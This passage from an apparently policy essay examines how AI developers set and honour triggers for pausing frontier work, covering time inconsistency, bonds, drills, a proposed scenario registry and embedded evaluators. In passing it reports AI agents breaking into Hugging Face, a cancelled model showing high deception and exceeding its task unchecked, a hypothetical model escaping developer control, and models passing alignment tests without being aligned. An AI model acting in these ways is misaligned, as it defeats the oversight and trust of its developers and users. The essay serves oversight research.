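Waiting for a narrower range is also risky, because the evidence comes late. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one unusually good model may be a fluke and should barely change the estimated trend. A careful analyst would therefore want several more models before declaring an acceleration. But if research is running at double speed, every three months of waiting brings six months of progress at the old pace. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing and found that on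 November 2 the company added an admission that it had, in the past, recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

Letting expectations count, as Anthropic did in its November announcement, is reasonable because a good forecast can give warning before the event. The timing formula would treat that warning as a negative reporting delay. But outsiders have to trust the forecast, and a rival deciding whether to believe the announcement has little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and according to Zinner this included forecasts for future models.

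The announcement also exposed a mismatch in the policy. The announcement concerned Anthropic's overall rate of progress, but the rule that can require an outside review applies to reports on "highly capable" models that cross the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not cross it. So the company could meet the threshold without having a model that the rule covered. A planner should describe a trigger and its consequences in the same terms, whether those are models, companies or countries.

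Any trigger based on AI's abilities will also need replacing as the tests become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A planner who bases a trigger on a test score should choose the next test before models reach the top score on the current one.

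Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things that don't depend on such tests: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. If several companies published these figures and outside evaluators checked them, a planner could use them to set triggers for both faster AI progress and growing restraint.

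## Making sure a trigger is acted on

A well-chosen trigger shows a developer when to change its plan, but somebody still has to make the change, often when it is most expensive. Suppose a developer has promised to pause training if its tests show that a model can break into well-protected computer systems without help. The tests come back positive while a large customer is waiting for the model and a rival is about to release its own. The developer's managers have several ways to avoid pausing.

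AI companies can change their triggers because they wrote them. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in five months. It gave good reasons, but it didn't need an outsider's consent.

Managers can also dispute the evidence that a trigger has been met. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. When the evidence is this unclear, a self-serving manager can justify carrying on with the same reasons an honest one would give.

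Even a careful reviewer may not be able to reach a conclusion before a model is released. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. It still accepted that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk, but it relied on evidence that appeared after Anthropic had released the model, including METR's own tests.

Companies also have a financial reason to carry on, because a pause loses sales now, while the disaster it might prevent is uncertain and would mostly hurt other people. Mengesha points out that vagueness is useful in a negotiation. A company that hasn't said when it would stop can offer to stop in return for something from a regulator or a rival.

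### Time inconsistency

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a general form of this problem, called *time inconsistency*. A plan can be the best option when somebody makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build defences there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once a town exists, the government would rather protect it than let it flood. So they build on the flood plain anyway, even if the government meant what it said.

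A developer's promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer gains 5 points as soon as people believe the promise, because a rival agrees to hold back and regulators become easier to deal with. The trigger has a 40 percent chance of firing, and pausing would then lose the developer 3 points. Making and keeping the promise is therefore worth 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8 points on average.

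Once the trigger fires, however, the developer already has its 5 points and can save 3 by finding a reason not to pause. The rival and the regulators can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise, and the developer never gets the 5 points. It would have been better off if it could have committed itself to pausing in a way it couldn't later undo.

It is also a mistake for a planner to bind itself too tightly to a trigger, because the trigger may turn out to be wrong. But a planner that is free to respond to new information is also free to break an inconvenient promise, and outsiders often can't tell which it has done. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues for AI rules that change as people learn more, but lists weak oversight and capture by industry among the risks. It calls for minimum standards that are binding at any given time and that regulators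 can still improve.

### Six remedies

The simplest remedy is to name the person who decides and set a deadline. AI companies' policies already name decision-making bodies, but the plan also needs to cover what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If training continues until somebody stops it, postponing a meeting lets it continue. An automatic pause after ten days would instead require anyone who wants to continue to make the case for it on the record.

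A developer can also give an outside body the right to declare that the trigger has been met, so that the people who would lose money from a pause no longer judge whether one is due. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as one reason for dropping its promise to pause.

But Cotra's doubts about the evidence apply to outsiders too. An auditor's verdict may rest on judgement that nobody else can check, and a company that loses months of work because of it will want to see the reasoning. The Dutch rule of requiring stronger evidence for larger responses helps, because it would let outsiders order further tests or an early review on weak evidence, but not a long pause.

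Publishing the reasons for revising a trigger helps outsiders judge whether the developer has learned something or just wants to avoid acting, but it doesn't prevent the revision. Publication would work better with a delay. A developer could let stricter triggers take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months. This would keep the developer from loosening a trigger that was about to fire.

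A *forfeitable bond* is money that a developer deposits with somebody else and loses if it doesn't act when the trigger is met. With a bond worth 4 points, the developer in the example loses 3 points by pausing and 4 by carrying on, so it pauses and keeps the bond. People can now believe its promise, which is worth 3.8 points again. If outsiders had only a 50 percent chance of finding out that the trigger had been met, the bond would need to be worth more than 6 points, so bonds work best alongside good inspection.

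A bond also lets a developer ignore a trigger that fired by mistake. If a faulty test set off the trigger and pausing would lose the developer 10 points, it could give up its 4-point bond and carry on. But a developer that expects to win a decisive race might give up any bond it could afford to post.

Drills show whether people can carry out the plan. The Environment Agency closes the Thames Barrier every month to test it, although river conditions rarely require closing it. An AI company could similarly practise stopping a training run, or have its staff talk through a hypothetical crisis step by step. It might learn that the only person authorized to stop the run is on a flight, or that the cloud provider's emergency number connects to a sales office. Drills also measure how long a decision takes, so the company doesn't have to guess this when working out how late a signal could arrive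 and still be useful.

Finally, a plan needs fixed review dates, because people who are busy and doing well rarely choose to reopen one. In AI, a lot can happen between reviews, so somebody also needs the power to bring one forward. Reuel and Undheim suggest that a rule based on computing power could state what would reopen it, such as algorithms that achieve the same result with much less computing power. An outside evaluator should be able to call an early review too, since the developer may prefer to wait.

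### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would combine most of these remedies and apply them to several organizations at once. A public authority would run it. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and write the standards for auditing the plans, making it harder for companies or officials to shape the scenarios and standards to suit their own interests.

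The scenarios would include cases that don't fit current safety policies. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Another example is a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures in biological laboratories.

AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for every scenario that concerns them. Each plan would state what would make them act, what they would do, and the money and staff they had set aside. The plans would share a format so that reviewers could compare them, and carry a date stamp so that nobody could later falsely claim to have planned something else. The public could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the organizations involved would see the plans.

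The reviewers would then look for gaps and overlaps. In the case of the escaped model, the developer might plan to ask a cloud provider to shut down the servers the model was using. The cloud provider might plan to wait for a government order, and the government agency might plan to issue one only after receiving a full technical report from the developer, which takes three days. Each plan is reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running for three days. The reviewers would find this delay in the registry before an emergency happened.

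Organizations with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. They would also post bonds or buy insurance, and would forfeit the money if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The authority would update their scores after drills and real incidents. Organizations with poor scores would face more intensive audits and have to hold more capital.

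One weakness is that filers choose their own triggers. A company that wanted to protect its bond could file a trigger so high that it would never fire, and the reviewers would have to notice this and mark the plan down. Mengesha also expects some organizations to file detailed plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and others to treat filing as all the preparation they need.

Companies have several reasons to resist the registry. Written triggers expose the trade-offs a company is making and limit its managers' freedom. Good triggers take a lot of work to develop before they bring any benefit, and a bad one can be worse than none, because false alarms damage a plan's credibility and create pressure to relax it. The indicators also need constant funding. Without it, they decline into occasional check-ins that provide no warning and then look like a waste of money. Companies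 will also object to any rule that seems to bind them more tightly than their competitors.

A basic version could start with a set of scenarios, regular exercises, some willing participants and a body to review their plans. Mengesha argues that openness may improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments, and that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. The argument is persuasive for organizations that want to work together but don't know one another's plans. Openness does much less to solve time inconsistency, because without a bond a company loses little by ignoring the plan it filed.

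### Nuclear, health and infrastructure precedents

Mengesha draws on three existing systems, each of which solves a different part of the problem.

| System | What it provides | Who sets it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale | Shared terms for how serious a nuclear accident is | The country where the accident happens | That country may be slow to admit how serious it is |
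| International Health Regulations | A duty to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time | The affected country reports, and the World Health Organization can declare an emergency | Other countries may not act on the declaration |
| US Sector Risk Management Agencies | One agency for each industry, such as energy or water, that brings its owners and operators together | The agency | It covers one country, and AI incidents cross industries |

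The nuclear scale saves people from arguing about words during an accident, but it depends on an honest rating. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan took a month to raise its rating to the highest level.

The health regulations go further by letting an outsider declare that the trigger has been met, and COVID-19 tested that power. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's expert committee was divided over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The organization declared one a week later, on January 30, but many governments took few strong measures until March. The declaration came fairly quickly, but the regulations did not penalize governments for doing little in response. An AI agreement that copied only the power to declare an emergency could fail in the same way.

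The infrastructure agencies offer the most modest and most easily copied feature: everyone knows in advance who will call the meeting.

AI makes this harder. A nuclear accident is easy to recognize, but an AI failure might begin as a computer fault and end as a laboratory accident. There may also be less time to respond. Under the older systems, trust grew over decades and procedures improved after disasters, but relying on disasters to learn about advanced AI would be dangerous.

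### OpenAI acts on its own triggers

In 2026, OpenAI showed that a company can act on a trigger it has set for itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

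OpenAI slowed down while it was unsure whether Astra met the critical threshold, which is a good way to deal with disputed evidence. If a company has to act only when somebody proves that a model is dangerous, it can carry on whenever there is doubt. OpenAI's caution proved justified. By September 1, according to OpenAI, further tests had convinced it that Astra did meet the threshold. It had restarted a large training run four days earlier, after putting new security measures in place, and it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

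In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

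Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons was largely consistent with OpenAI's commercial interests, though a company worried only about this quarter's sales might have found a reason to release it. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI had planned for the model to do more complex work with less human help. Customers would not have wanted a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions while nobody was watching. OpenAI also had a replacement within weeks, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A harder test would be a model that pleased customers, failed only on a rare but catastrophic danger, and had no successor ready.

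OpenAI's triggers didn't bind anyone else. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By late September, Cotra reported that both companies had slowed their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The companies may have influenced each other, or each may have reacted to the same incidents.

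### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have also begun to let outsiders watch more closely. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release. As Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains, those tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

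EconoTimes reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The French technology site Clubic stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

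In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
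|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on models used only internally |

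The last restriction is awkward, because some of the worst dangers may arise in models that the public never uses. The full version of Transluce's findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board could act on a finding about an internal model. A rival or a government relying on the public report would not learn of it. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

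Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment caused a similar problem. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say when they depended on redacted material, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that would speed them up. This is reasonable in a race, but it means outsiders see the least evidence when coordination is weak and they most need it.

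OpenAI's terms also fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In September, shortly after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

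OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but sees it as an apparent retreat from Altman's pledge. It looks like a mild case of time inconsistency, because the promise was easy to make in September and the company had to work out the details after public attention had moved on. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the company was retreating or just starting small.

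Better access won't be enough if nobody has to act on the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. At both companies, evaluators can inform the public and embarrass management, but management still decides whether to stop.

### Triggers between rivals

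In OpenAI's case, one company set the trigger, ran the tests, made the decision and bore most of the loss. A conditional promise between companies is harder to carry out because each has to act on evidence about the other. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with both companies' permission it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise to hold back. A yes or no might be enough, which would protect their technical secrets. Nobody has tried this, and no AI company is known to have posted a bond that it would lose by breaking such a promise.

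Between states, it is difficult even to find someone to hold the bond. In *AI 2040*, America and China place data centres within each other's reach, and these are in effect a bond. Forethought objected that the injured country might not dare to collect it. A bond between states therefore has to be something the injured side can take without starting a fight or ruining itself. There is also no evaluator that both Washington and Beijing would let into their companies, and the audits due under the White House Accord cover only American companies.

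Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic for now and would begin with national registries, or with agreements between friendly countries such as the United States and Britain. Countries could connect these arrangements later if their procedures were compatible. This could give them useful practice fairly soon, but it would leave the American and Chinese governments without a tested way to respond to each other's triggers.

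### A checklist for adaptive plans

A plan that doesn't name a trigger, a response and a person who decides is only a statement of good intentions. A reader can put these questions to any plan that calls itself adaptive:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What observable result starts the change of plan? | Words such as "significant" or "unacceptable", with no test attached |
| What will the developer do, and has it already prepared? | A promise to "consider further measures" |
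| Who decides, by what date, and what happens if they don't? | Work continues until somebody stops it |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear? | The developer can carry on until somebody proves there is a danger |
| Who else can declare the trigger met? | Only the people who would lose money by acting |
| Who can loosen the trigger, and how soon does the change take effect? | The developer can loosen it on the day it would have fired |
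| What does the developer lose if it doesn't act? | Nothing except some good publicity |
| Has anyone rehearsed the response? | Nobody knows how long it takes to stop |
| When is the next review, and who can bring it forward? | There is no date, or only the developer can call one |
| Have the others that the plan relies on agreed to do their part? | The plan assumes help that nobody has promised |
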